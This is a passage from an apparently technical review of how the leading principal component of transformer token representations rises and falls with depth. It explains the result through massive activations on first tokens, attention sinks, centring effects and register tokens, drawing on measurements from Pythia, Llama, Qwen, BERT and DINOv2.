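| Layer 10 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 4.0–4.5 |
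| Layer 11 | 64.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4.1–4.4 |
| Final normalisation | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 3.9–4.1 |

Training makes almost no difference to the spectrum at the embedding. Pythia adds no position vectors, so repeated words have identical rows and produce large components whether the weights are random or learned. Repeated words probably also explain why the untrained networks stay near 4% at every depth, far above the 0.16% expected from independent noise. Wu and colleagues plotted a far more dominant direction in their untrained models, in part because they did not centre the token vectors.

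PC1's rise takes four layers. Its share increases most at layer 2, from 21% to 59%. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so it understates growth once one direction is already large. The ratio grows more at layer 3, where it increases almost ninefold, than at layer 2, where it increases between five- and sixfold.

PC1's share of the variance hardly changes from layer 3 to layer 6. PC2's share drops below 1%, mostly because PC1's growth increases the total variance. As a fraction of the variance outside PC1, PC2 rises from 4.7% at the embedding to 11% at layer 4. The rest of the spectrum is therefore somewhat less even than at the embedding, but far more even than PC1's 93% share would suggest.

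PC1's dominance starts to decline earlier than its share of the variance suggests. The ratio of PC1's variance to the variance in the other directions peaks at layer 4 and has halved by layer 8, when PC1 still holds 87% of the variance. By layer 10 the ratio is 1/17 of its peak. If PC1's variance stayed constant over those six layers, the variance in the other directions would have to grow 17-fold, which corresponds to vectors about four times as long in those directions.

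The trend breaks at layer 11, where PC1 rises from 45% to 64% of the variance and PC2 falls from 8% to 2%. A new direction may have become dominant in the last layer, but the variances alone are not enough to determine whether PC1 is the same direction in both layers.

The final LayerNorm then cuts PC1's share to 6%. It brings all token vectors to a similar length, so most of the 64% at layer 11 must have come from differences in length between them, or from coordinates that LayerNorm's learned scale shrinks. The model computes its next-token scores from these normalised vectors, whose PC1 share is only slightly above that of an untrained network.

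Larger models follow a similar course, though the last layers differ. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 93.8% of the variance at layer 3, 93.0% at layer 12 and 11.1% at layer 23, the last layer, before any final normalisation. The height of the plateau also varies between model families. Across the ten decoders they studied, PC1's share at the middle layer ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

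### The compression valley

Skean and colleagues had reported the same pattern in early 2025, as a mid-depth "compression valley" in the entropy of the spectrum. They computed the entropy for single passages of Wikipedia text, without centring, at every layer of three trained models. The entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M and then recovered, while in BERT it stayed high throughout. Mamba, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper valleys.

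The text also affects the curve. In Pythia-410M, repeating more of the tokens in a passage lowered the entropy mainly in the middle layers, and replacing tokens with random ones raised it mainly in the first few layers.

Skean and colleagues also measured the entropy after each step within a layer. The outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed, and the large drop in entropy appeared after the skip connection added them to the running vector. They interpret this as the model filtering information. A simpler explanation is that once one layer makes a token's running vector extremely long, the vector stays long in the following layers, even if those layers' outputs are well spread over directions.

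Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues extended the measurements to models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. For six of them, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Bloom 1.7B, they averaged the entropy over about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The entropy fell when the first token's vector became extremely long, typically within the first six layers, and recovered near the output. Each model's entropy fell at the same layer whatever the prompt, which in Pythia-410M was layer 5. Samples of 5,000 texts each from collections of code, web prose and harder mathematics gave very similar curves.

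In Llama 3 8B, the entropy dropped to 0.02 at the bottom of the valley. The paper describes this quantity both as normalised entropy and as bits, but either way the effective rank was below 1.2, so nearly all of the squared size lay along one direction.

The evidence for the largest models is thinner, because the curves for Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B come from a single mathematics problem. The smaller models give consistent results across thousands of prompts, so this problem is unlikely to be misleading, but it cannot show how much the larger models' curves vary between prompts.

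### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these profiles to propose that decoders process text in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and tokens exchange information. From about 20% to 85% of the depth, the spectrum is compressed and many heads attend mostly to the first token, so they have little effect on the running vectors. In the last 15%, the spectrum broadens again and attention becomes local, with some heads attending mainly to the current token and others to the one before it.

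The attention measurements support the first boundary. The average normalised entropy of the attention weights starts at about 0.7 to 0.75 and falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the spectrum collapses. At the other boundary, attention varies more between models. It stays narrow in the late layers of models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, but spreads out again in the others. The percentages are approximate, since the first phase lasts only one layer in some models.

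Pythia-160M fits the account reasonably well. PC1 passes 90% at layer 3, a quarter of the way through, and falls below half at layer 10. However, the climb is more gradual than "phase" implies, since PC1 is already at 21% after two layers. The spectra also don't fully support the names of the phases, because a network could reach a low entropy by lengthening one token's vector while keeping all the information about the others.

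Two other studies found the valley with different measures. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computed the participation ratio and effective rank of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All eight had a bottleneck in the middle layers. The Qwen models also had an early peak, so their effective dimension rose before it fell.

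Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured the centred effective rank of single prompts in 14 decoders from four families, using 12 sets of questions with answer options. In every model, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose. The main curves cover only five depths, so they locate the minimum roughly, but measurements at every layer on reworded prompts also showed a minimum. The curve was flat at the start of training, in line with the untrained Pythia-160M.

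The centred and uncentred measurements agree because centring has little effect when one token's vector is much longer than the rest. In a 128-token text, the average vector contains only 1/128 of that token's vector, so subtracting the average removes less than 1% of the total squared length.

Eliasof interprets the late rise as the stage at which the model compares the candidate answers, because the covariance between tokens in the late layers follows the prompt's division into context and options. The reopened directions may carry this comparison in such prompts, but it cannot be the general reason for the rise, since Eliasof found the same profile when models generated open-ended text, with no options to compare.

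### How ordinary tokens reopen the spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the long token's length levels off or decreases in the late layers while the other tokens grow much longer. Every layer adds to the other tokens' running vectors, so their lengths gradually approach the long token's, and the spectrum can recover even if the long token does not shrink.

A simple model shows what this does to the singular values. Suppose that a text has N tokens, all perpendicular, and that the first is k times as long as each of the others. The squared singular values are then proportional to k², once, and 1, N−1 times, so the leading share is

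p₁ = k² / (k² + N − 1).

For 128 tokens this gives the following values, with the effective rank computed from weights of σ².

| Length of the first token relative to the others, k | Leading share | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 88% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 44% | 30 |
| 3 | 7% | 118 |

Only the relative lengths of the tokens change from row to row. Their directions stay the same, and X has rank 128 throughout. Reducing k from 1,000 to 100 lowers the leading share by about one percentage point, but reducing it from 30 to 10 halves the share. The spectrum can therefore look unchanged for many layers while the lengths converge, and the leading share can then fall within a few layers.

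This matches the timing that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed. The average length of the ordinary tokens begins to rise at about 40–60% of the depth, well before the phase they call refinement. Over the whole recovery, the ratio of the long token's length to that of the others falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10.

Delisle and Tan found that about 0.8% of tokens in Qwen3-8B, roughly one in every 128-token sequence, have far longer vectors than the rest. They measured a PC1 share of 99.7% at layer 7, 99.1% at layer 18 and 75.0% at layer 30, out of 36 layers. If the long vectors all point the same way, they must be about 200, 115 and 19 times as long as the others to produce these shares.

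The last of these estimates is consistent with a separate test. At layer 30, excluding tokens more than 10 times the median length removed the 0.8%, but a cut-off of 20 times removed almost none of them. At layers 7 and 18, the cut-off of 20 removed all of them. So the relative length of these tokens probably fell by almost half between layers 7 and 18, although the leading share changed by only 0.6 points.

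Gemma 7B reaches the same state in a different way. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, all its token vectors start out very long. The first token's vector stays long while the others shrink, so one singular value comes to dominate the spectrum. The other vectors lengthen again in the late layers.

### BERT's spectrum narrows without a valley

The spectrum changes differently in encoders. In *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2022) plotted the singular values of BERT's token representations for sentences from two standard language-understanding datasets. On the dataset of sentence pairs that might be paraphrases, the distribution became more skewed from layer 0 to layer 7 to layer 12, and the median normalised singular value fell from 0.12 to 0.04. If the normalisation divides by σ₁, half of the squared singular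 values at layer 12 were less than 0.16% of the largest. None of the singular values was zero.

The paper proves that every token lies within a distance of σₖ₊₁ from the subspace spanned by the first k singular directions. This holds because removing those directions from X leaves a matrix whose largest singular value is σₖ₊₁, and no row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value. When the median singular value falls, the first half of the singular directions therefore locates every token more precisely, relative to the overall scale.

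LayerNorm keeps BERT's tokens at roughly equal lengths, so a large leading share in the uncentred spectrum has to come from alignment between tokens rather than from one enormously long token, as it can in Pythia. Yan and colleagues measured this alignment directly and found that the average cosine between tokens rose with depth, along with the skewness. Alignment also fits the pretrained averages of Wu and colleagues, in which tokens gradually moved into a narrower region.

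This does not necessarily conflict with the high entropy that Skean and colleagues measured in BERT, because the two results concern different parts of the spectrum. Entropy with weights of σ² depends mainly on the larger singular values, so if the lower half shrinks threefold, the median falls threefold but the entropy may change little. A moderate narrowing would also look nearly flat on a plot that includes Pythia's much deeper valley. The two papers used different texts, and possibly different BERT models, since Yan and colleagues mention that task labels influence the last layer.

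They use that influence to explain an exception in the second dataset, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The distribution narrowed over the earlier layers but was more even again at layer 12. Labels cannot be the general explanation for this late change, because it also occurs in decoders without labels. In decoders, it occurs because token lengths become more equal. BERT's tokens already have similar lengths, so that mechanism does not apply, and labels remain a plausible explanation there.

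### Is next-token prediction responsible?

Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from the ones before it. They cite the contrast between Pythia and BERT, as well as results from image models. AIM, a transformer that predicts the next patch of an image, had an entropy valley, while four image models with other training objectives appeared to change more steadily from layer to layer.

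One of those four was DINOv2, which learns by matching different views of the same image. Delisle and Tan later found that the first principal component held 96% of the variance of the patch vectors after layer 8 of the base-sized DINOv2. They pooled patches from many images, so their measure differs from the entropy of a single input. Still, the result shows that a dominant direction can form in the later middle of a network without autoregressive training. The position of LayerNorm is a better candidate than autoregressive training for explaining part of the difference between Pythia and BERT, since the running vectors can grow freely in both DINOv2 and Pythia.

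Autoregressive training does not always produce a deep valley in normalised entropy. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares a language model of constant width with one whose middle layers are narrower. In the constant-width model, the entropy dropped almost to zero in the middle layers. In the narrowed model, it fell somewhat in the early layers but stayed higher through the narrow section and the final layers.

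Some transformers have the opposite profile. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) examines a model that makes predictions from tabular data, and counts the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. This number rises sharply in the first layers, stays high through the middle and falls near the output. The rows of X here represent entries to be predicted, not successive words, so the result does not contradict the findings for language models, but it shows that not all trained transformers have a mid-depth valley.

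The valley is also less directly connected with useful representations than it first seemed. Skean and colleagues tested the vectors from each layer on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering, and found that an intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, which they linked to compression. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), however, finds that representations at 40–60% of the depth perform poorly on meaning and depend most on which words a text contains. These layers are around the point where entropy is lowest and begins to recover. Good intermediate layers may therefore lie on either side of the bottom of the valley.

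### Disagreement about the last layers

Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) report results that seem to rule out a late recovery. In *ShiftRAG*, a paper on retrieving documents to help language models answer questions, they measured the effective rank of token representations in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The covariance between different tokens generally rose with depth, and the effective rank "decreases or remains low in deeper layers". They call this rank collapse and say it is particularly clear in the late layers. Models further trained for both retrieval and text generation, such as OneGen, generally had even lower effective ranks in those layers.

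Three of the four models belong to the families in which Chakraborty and colleagues found a mid-layer bottleneck, and Eliasof found a late rise in both Qwen and Mistral models. These findings may be partly compatible with those of Ko and colleagues. An effective rank that "remains low" over most of the second half of a network is consistent with a valley, because the spectrum often widens again only in the last few layers. Ko and colleagues present their results as curves, and a small rise at the end would not contradict their description.

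The choice of vectors may explain the rest. Ko and colleagues' proposed training method scales each token to length 1 and then penalises similarity between tokens. If their effective rank also used unit-length, uncentred vectors, the long first token would have no special weight, and the measure would depend on how closely the ordinary tokens align. That alignment could increase with depth even as the spectrum of the running vectors spreads over more directions. For example, if the tokens of a text shared a large common component in the last layer, the uncentred effective rank would be low, but the centred one could be high.

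A late recovery in the running vectors of decoders seems likely, since it appears with both centred and uncentred measures and in many models. The extent of the recovery before the final normalisation varies widely, even within one family. For example, the last-layer share is 64% in Pythia-160M and 11% in Pythia-1.4B.

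## What creates the leading component in trained networks?

In a trained decoder, the leading component comes mostly from a few tokens, usually including the first, whose vectors are tens to thousands of times longer than the rest. These vectors are so long because a handful of their coordinates have very large values, which early MLP layers produce and skip connections carry through most of the network. In an untrained network, the leading component comes instead from something that all the tokens have in common.

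### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates per token, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence gives about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were massive. The published percentiles imply that, in a text of that length, those four account for at least 96% of the squared size of X.

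The massive values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They barely depended on the text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest value averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the second averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83).

The two long tokens in LLaMA2-7B may add to the same singular direction rather than produce two large singular values. The model's four massive values had sizes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the larger pair belongs to one token and the smaller pair to the other, the ratios between the two coordinates are 1.69 and 1.68. If the signs also match, the two vectors are less than half a degree apart.

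Models differ in which tokens carry the massive values. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only on the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, whatever word it was. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, they also appeared on punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". An analyst who wants to remove the leading component therefore has to know which tokens to leave out for each model.

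### The layers that write and cancel them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive values to individual blocks, counting each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks. One or two early blocks add the massive values to the running vector, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The table converts the paper's block numbers into layer numbers, counted from 1.

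| Model | Layers | Written by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLPs 45–47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLPs 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | attention 40 |

Only MLP blocks write the values, though attention sometimes helps to cancel them. Between the writing and the cancellation, a typical block adds only 1/1,000 to 1/100 of what these coordinates already contain, so the values hardly change. The cancellation comes very late, after the norms of ordinary tokens have begun to grow and the leading component's share has begun to fall.

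Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations always start in a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7. Before layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as the others, and within that layer its values grow several hundredfold. They report such a layer in models of several sizes and families.

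However, more than one layer can write the values. The table lists two writing blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found more than one stage in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. In Pythia-160M, the leading share rose over four layers. As a general rule, it is safer to say that a few early MLPs write the values, and that often one of them writes nearly all of what they add.

### How an MLP can lengthen one token

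An MLP applies the same weights to every token, so it can single out a token only if that token's input is distinctive. In a decoder, the first token attends only to itself. This probably helps make its input recognisable even in a model such as Qwen3-4B, which adds no start token, so the first token can be any word.

The normalisation before the MLP helps create the leading component. RMSNorm brings every token to the same length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. If the scales are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) have equal length before scaling but lengths 20 and 2 after it. Shi and colleagues measured this effect in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where an unusually large part of the first token's output lay in coordinates with large scales. RMSNorm therefore produced a much longer vector for this token than for the others, and the MLP amplified it further.

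In the SwiGLU MLPs of Llama and Qwen, which multiply two projections of the input, one projection first passes through a smooth function, SiLU. For large positive numbers, SiLU returns nearly the number it receives. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the first token's inputs were in this range in LLaMA 2 7B, and that the two projections behind the massive values were almost parallel. The product of two nearly parallel projections is roughly a square. For a massive coordinate k, the output is then approximately

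λₖ (s · h)² = λₖ d cos²φ,

where h is the normalised input, which has length √d, s is a fixed unit direction, φ is the angle between them and λₖ is a constant for that coordinate. (The last line of the paper's own derivation drops both squares.)

The square makes the MLP very selective. In 4,096 dimensions, a random input has a cosine of about 0.016 with any fixed direction, whereas an input that closely matches s might have a cosine of 0.9. The second cosine is 56 times larger, so its output is more than 3,000 times larger. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together, in fixed ratios set by the constants λₖ. The text affects only their common factor.

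The two accounts describe the same computation, but Shi and colleagues treat the learned scales as part of RMSNorm, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorb them into the weights of the MLP. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether a token develops massive activations. This coordinate has a fixed position in each model, and massive activations appear once its value is large enough or, in some models, small enough. This is consistent with a shared direction s if s lies mostly along that coordinate.

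The quadratic mechanism cannot be the only cause of massive activations, because they also occur in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs use GELU and don't multiply two projections. In general, massive activations require an MLP whose output for one kind of input is extremely large and always points in the same direction.

### How long vectors become attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of a head's attention but contains little useful information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink at the first token if that token gets at least 30% of the head's attention, averaged over the text. By this measure, 85% to 100% of the heads in the compressed layers of Llama 3 8B have one.

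The model normalises each vector before computing queries and keys, so attention depends directly on the direction of the first token's vector, not its length. With the average values from LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm turns this vector into roughly (55, −33, 0, 0, …) before the learned scales are applied. A coordinate that started at 0.2 ends up at 0.004, so hardly anything specific to the text is left. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and training can adjust the queries to match it.

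Sun, Chen and colleagues saw the result in the attention scores of LLaMA2-7B. The massive values first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the two tokens that carry them. Scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for those two tokens are slightly positive. The softmax turns this gap into a large difference in weight. If one token has a score of 2 and 127 others have a score of −5, the first gets about 90% of the attention.

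Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but only the massive activations account for the leading component. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that, across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in the entropy of X, but only at 0.58 with changes in the proportion of heads that have a sink. They also mention models in which sinks persist after the spectrum has broadened. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing where the model normalises, and the sinks remained. They could also suppress either the sinks or the massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

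Why training produces such extreme values is less settled. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs a constant term in its attention and uses the first token to store it. Models they trained with an extra learned key and value vector in each attention layer did not develop massive activations. OpenAI's GPT OSS models have a simpler version, a learned score that takes up attention but has no value vector. They still develop massive activations, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the missing value vector is the reason.

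### One long token forces a large leading share

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single long vector is enough to create a dominant singular value, whatever the other tokens look like. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let θᵢ be the angle between token i and x₀, and let α be the average of cos²θᵢ over the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths. Then

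σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof is short. σ₁² is the largest value that ‖Xv‖² can take for any unit vector v, so every choice of v gives a lower bound. Choose the direction of the first token, v = x₀/‖x₀‖. The product Xv lists how far each token reaches along v. For the first token this is its whole length, ‖x₀‖, and for token i it is ‖xᵢ‖ cos θᵢ. Squaring and adding gives

‖Xv‖² = ‖x₀‖² + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ = M + αR,

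and σ₁² is at least this large. The squared entries of X add up to M + R, so the leading share satisfies

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R).

Suppose the first token has length 10 and the other 127 have length 1 and are perpendicular to it. Then M = 100, R = 127 and α = 0, so the leading share is at least 100/227, or 44%. This minimum rises to 98.7% if the first token has length 100, and to 99.99% if it has length 1,000. These match the shares found earlier for 128 perpendicular tokens, but here they are minimums that hold however the 127 ordinary tokens are arranged among themselves. The arrangement still matters when the first token is only 10 times longer. If the ordinary tokens were all identical, their combined σ² would be 127 against the first token's 100, so the leading share would be 56% and v₁ would point along the ordinary tokens. This can't happen when the first token is 100 times longer,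 because the ordinary tokens together have only 1.3% of the squared size.

Alignment raises the lower bound. If every ordinary token is at 60 degrees to the first, α is 0.25, and the bound for a first token of length 10 rises from 44% to 58%. If the first token is no longer than the rest, as in BERT, only alignment can raise the bound, from 0.8% at α = 0 to 26% at α = 0.25.

In trained decoders, length matters far more than alignment. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared M and αR in Pythia 410M, averaging over 100 texts. In the compressed middle layers, αR was much smaller than M, and σ₁² nearly equalled both M and the total squared size of X. The leading pattern over tokens, u₁, must therefore be close to (1, 0, 0, …), whereas a direction shared by all tokens would spread it evenly across them.

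The theorem covers one long token, but many models have several. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that n long tokens would still confine most of X to at most n directions. In practice the number is often closer to one, because the ratios between the massive coordinates barely change from token to token.

### Removing the long token from Llama 3 8B

The theorem shows that a long first-token vector is sufficient for a dominant singular value. To test whether it is the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP's contribution to the first token's vector at the first layer of Llama 3 8B. They kept the attention output for that token and processed every other token as usual.

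| Middle layers of Llama 3 8B | Normal | Without the MLP's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of X | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Heads with a sink at the first token | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of first token relative to others | over 100 times | at most 2 times |

This is strong causal evidence, because the intervention affects one token in one layer, and the compression of all the later layers disappears along with the sinks. (The paper gives the normal length ratio as about 100 in the text and about 1,000 in a caption.)

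It is unclear how much the spectrum broadened, because the entropy of 0.5 could be in bits or normalised. If it is in bits, the effective rank is only 1.4, and at least one direction still dominates. If it is a fraction of the maximum, a 128-token text would have an effective rank of about 11. The normalised reading fits better with a first-token vector of ordinary length. But 11 is still far below the 118 expected for random vectors, so the remaining tokens still share some directions.

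The experiment also doesn't prove that the first layer's MLP writes the massive values itself. Delisle and Tan found that the MLP with the largest output along PC1 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B was in the second layer. Both results could be right, because a later MLP only produces its huge output if its input points in the right direction, and removing the first MLP's contribution may change that direction.

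In other models, eliminating the compression required removing the contributions of more than one MLP. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed those of two MLPs in Qwen2 7B, in layers 3 and 4 (counting from zero), and four in Pythia 410M. Delisle and Tan identified the MLPs in the same two layers in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing some of the contributions reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. Lower caps on the massive values in Pythia 410M gave higher entropy.

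### What happens when first tokens are excluded

If the first token creates the leading component, dropping that token from X should remove the component. Delisle and Tan tested this on middle-layer activations from several models, pooling 128 passages of up to 128 tokens and recomputing PC1 after each exclusion. They also ran Llama and Gemma without the special start token that normally begins their input.

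| Model | Special start token | PC1, all tokens | PC1, first tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | added | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | left out | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | added | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | left out | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | none | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | none | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 99.9% | 99.7% |

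The 14.9% for Gemma comes from excluding both the first position and special tokens. Excluding only the first position in the stored array left PC1 at 66.7%, probably because the software pads short Gemma passages on the left, which often puts the start token later in the array.

GPT-2 and the usual version of Llama behave as expected. In Pythia and Qwen, excluding the first tokens leaves PC1's share of the variance close to 100%, but the ratio of its variance to that of all the other directions combined falls from 22 to 11 in Pythia-1.4B and from about 770 to about 310 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The first tokens were therefore responsible for roughly half of PC1's dominance in both models, and other long tokens were responsible for the rest.

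Delisle and Tan's counts of long vectors support this explanation. First positions make up about 1.3% of the tokens in these passages.

| Model | Tokens with very long vectors | PC1 after excluding first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 91.6% |

The first tokens account for nearly all the long vectors in GPT-2, fewer than half in Pythia-1.4B, and about two-thirds in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the long vectors in a model have similar lengths and directions, the variance of PC1 is roughly proportional to their number. Removing the first tokens should then lower the ratio from 22 to about 12 in Pythia-1.4B and from 770 to about 250 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The measured values, 11 and 310, are close, considering that the counts come from a different sample of text.

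PC1 stays dominant even when very few tokens have long vectors. The figures for Qwen-2.5-7B imply that its long vectors are about 200 times as long as the others. At that length, one such token in a thousand would give PC1 about 98% of the variance.

Across 65,535 tokens in the middle of Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's coefficient on PC1 and the length of its vector was above 0.999, and remained so when Delisle and Tan left out the first positions. Excluding tokens with long vectors, wherever they occur, is therefore a better test than excluding first tokens. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors reduced PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.

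The two runs without a start token show that the long vector can move to a different token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B without a start token, the massive activation was on the first full stop, not the first word. Adding a start token moved the massive activation from the full stop to the start token. Something similar probably happened in Llama-3.1-8B. When there is a start token, it is the only long token. Without one, the first word carries most of the leading component, but enough long tokens remain elsewhere to keep PC1 at 91%.

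In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, no ordinary token takes over when the start token is missing, and PC1 drops to 9%. The tokens that take over in other models also vary. A missing start token cannot fully explain long vectors at later positions, since GPT-2 has no start token in these runs and its long vectors still occur only at the first position. The studies so far describe these differences without explaining them. A likely factor is how each model's training data marked the beginnings of texts, since a model trained with a start token always present would not have needed to develop a substitute.

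### Image models and register tokens

Vision transformers, which treat square patches of an image as tokens, can have the same kind of leading component. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in many of the vision transformers they examined, again in fixed coordinates. But the patches with these activations varied from image to image, so there is no fixed position to exclude.

Delisle and Tan studied the dominant direction in DINOv2-base by comparing the standard model with versions that have registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. They used patch vectors from 512 small photographs. One version was trained with four registers. They made the others by adding a single register to the standard model, without retraining it, and redirecting the output of selected MLP neurons from the patches to the register. They chose the neurons that were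 most active on the patches with the longest vectors.

| DINOv2-base | PC1 share | Longest patch vector relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 times |
| 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 times |
| 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 times |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 times |

The leading component disappears when the long patches do. The version with 50 redirected neurons is the most informative because it has the same weights as the standard model. It shows that a small group of MLP neurons produces the dominant direction, much as a few early MLPs do in language models.

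Neither comparison shows that the model as a whole has lost its long vectors. Delisle and Tan computed PC1 from the patches alone, without the registers. Redirecting the neurons moved their large outputs to a token outside the measured matrix, so the drop from 96.2% to 4.0% resembles the effect of excluding the first token in GPT-2. A spectrum that included the registers could still have a dominant singular value.

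## Why do measurements of the leading component disagree?

In the untrained networks that Wu and colleagues plotted, one singular value is usually far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan measured three untrained copies of Pythia-160M and found that PC1 never held more than about 5% of the variance at any layer. These results describe different matrices, so they need not contradict each other.

| | Wu and colleagues | Delisle and Tan |
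|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | BERT, GPT-2, T5, ALBERT | Pythia-160M |
| Rows of X | tokens of one excerpt, about 128 | 65,705 tokens from 88 articles |
| Average token subtracted | no | yes |
| Random initialisations | not stated | three |

Both results could be true of the same network, since centring alone could account for the difference. This explanation is likely but untested, because neither paper reports both centred and uncentred spectra for the same untrained network.

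### What centring removes

Subtracting the average token vector x̄ from every row reduces the total squared size of X by N‖x̄‖². The fraction removed is therefore

m = N‖x̄‖² / Σ‖xᵢ‖².

In the earlier example, 128 unit vectors are at 60 degrees to one another, so each pair has a cosine of 0.5. The squared length of their average is (1 + 127 × 0.5)/128, or 0.504, so m is 50.4%. Centring removes the whole leading component, which lowers the leading share to 0.8%.

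Now suppose that the 128 tokens are perpendicular to each other, and that the first has length 100 and the others length 1. Subtracting their average shortens the first token only from 100 to 99.2.

| 128 tokens | Fraction removed, m | Leading share before centring | Leading share after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cosine of 0.5 | 50.4% | 50.4% | 0.8% |
| One token 100 times longer | 0.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

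Centring removes a direction that all tokens share, but not one that a few tokens create. It also removes at most one direction. The largest singular value of the centred matrix is never smaller than the second largest of the original, so if a spectrum has two dominant values, at least one remains after centring.

The direction of the average does not reliably show whether tokens share a direction or one long token dominates, but the fraction m clearly separates the two cases. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports that in both a shallow and a deep layer of a language model, the average vector aligns more closely with v₁ than with any other singular direction, and most tokens lie on the same side of it. A shared direction would produce this pattern, but one long token can produce a similar one. In the example with one long token, the average is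 also within 7 degrees of v₁, and every token has a positive component along it, though the component is tiny for 127 of them.

### Could centring explain the gap between the untrained networks?

Centring would remove the segment vector's contribution to the dominant singular values of BERT and ALBERT. Pythia has no segment vector, but its MLPs can produce a shared direction instead, as happened in the untrained feed-forward networks that Everett measured.

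A rough calculation suggests how large this direction might be in an untrained Pythia-160M. If every weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in BERT, each embedding is about 0.55 long and the first MLP's output is about 10 long, so the running vector after one layer consists mostly of MLP output. At this scale, GELU's positive average gives the MLP outputs of two unrelated tokens a cosine of about 0.11. Later MLPs add to the shared part, and attention amplifies it. With both effects included, the average cosine is about 0.13 after one layer, 0.35 after six and 0.45 after twelve.

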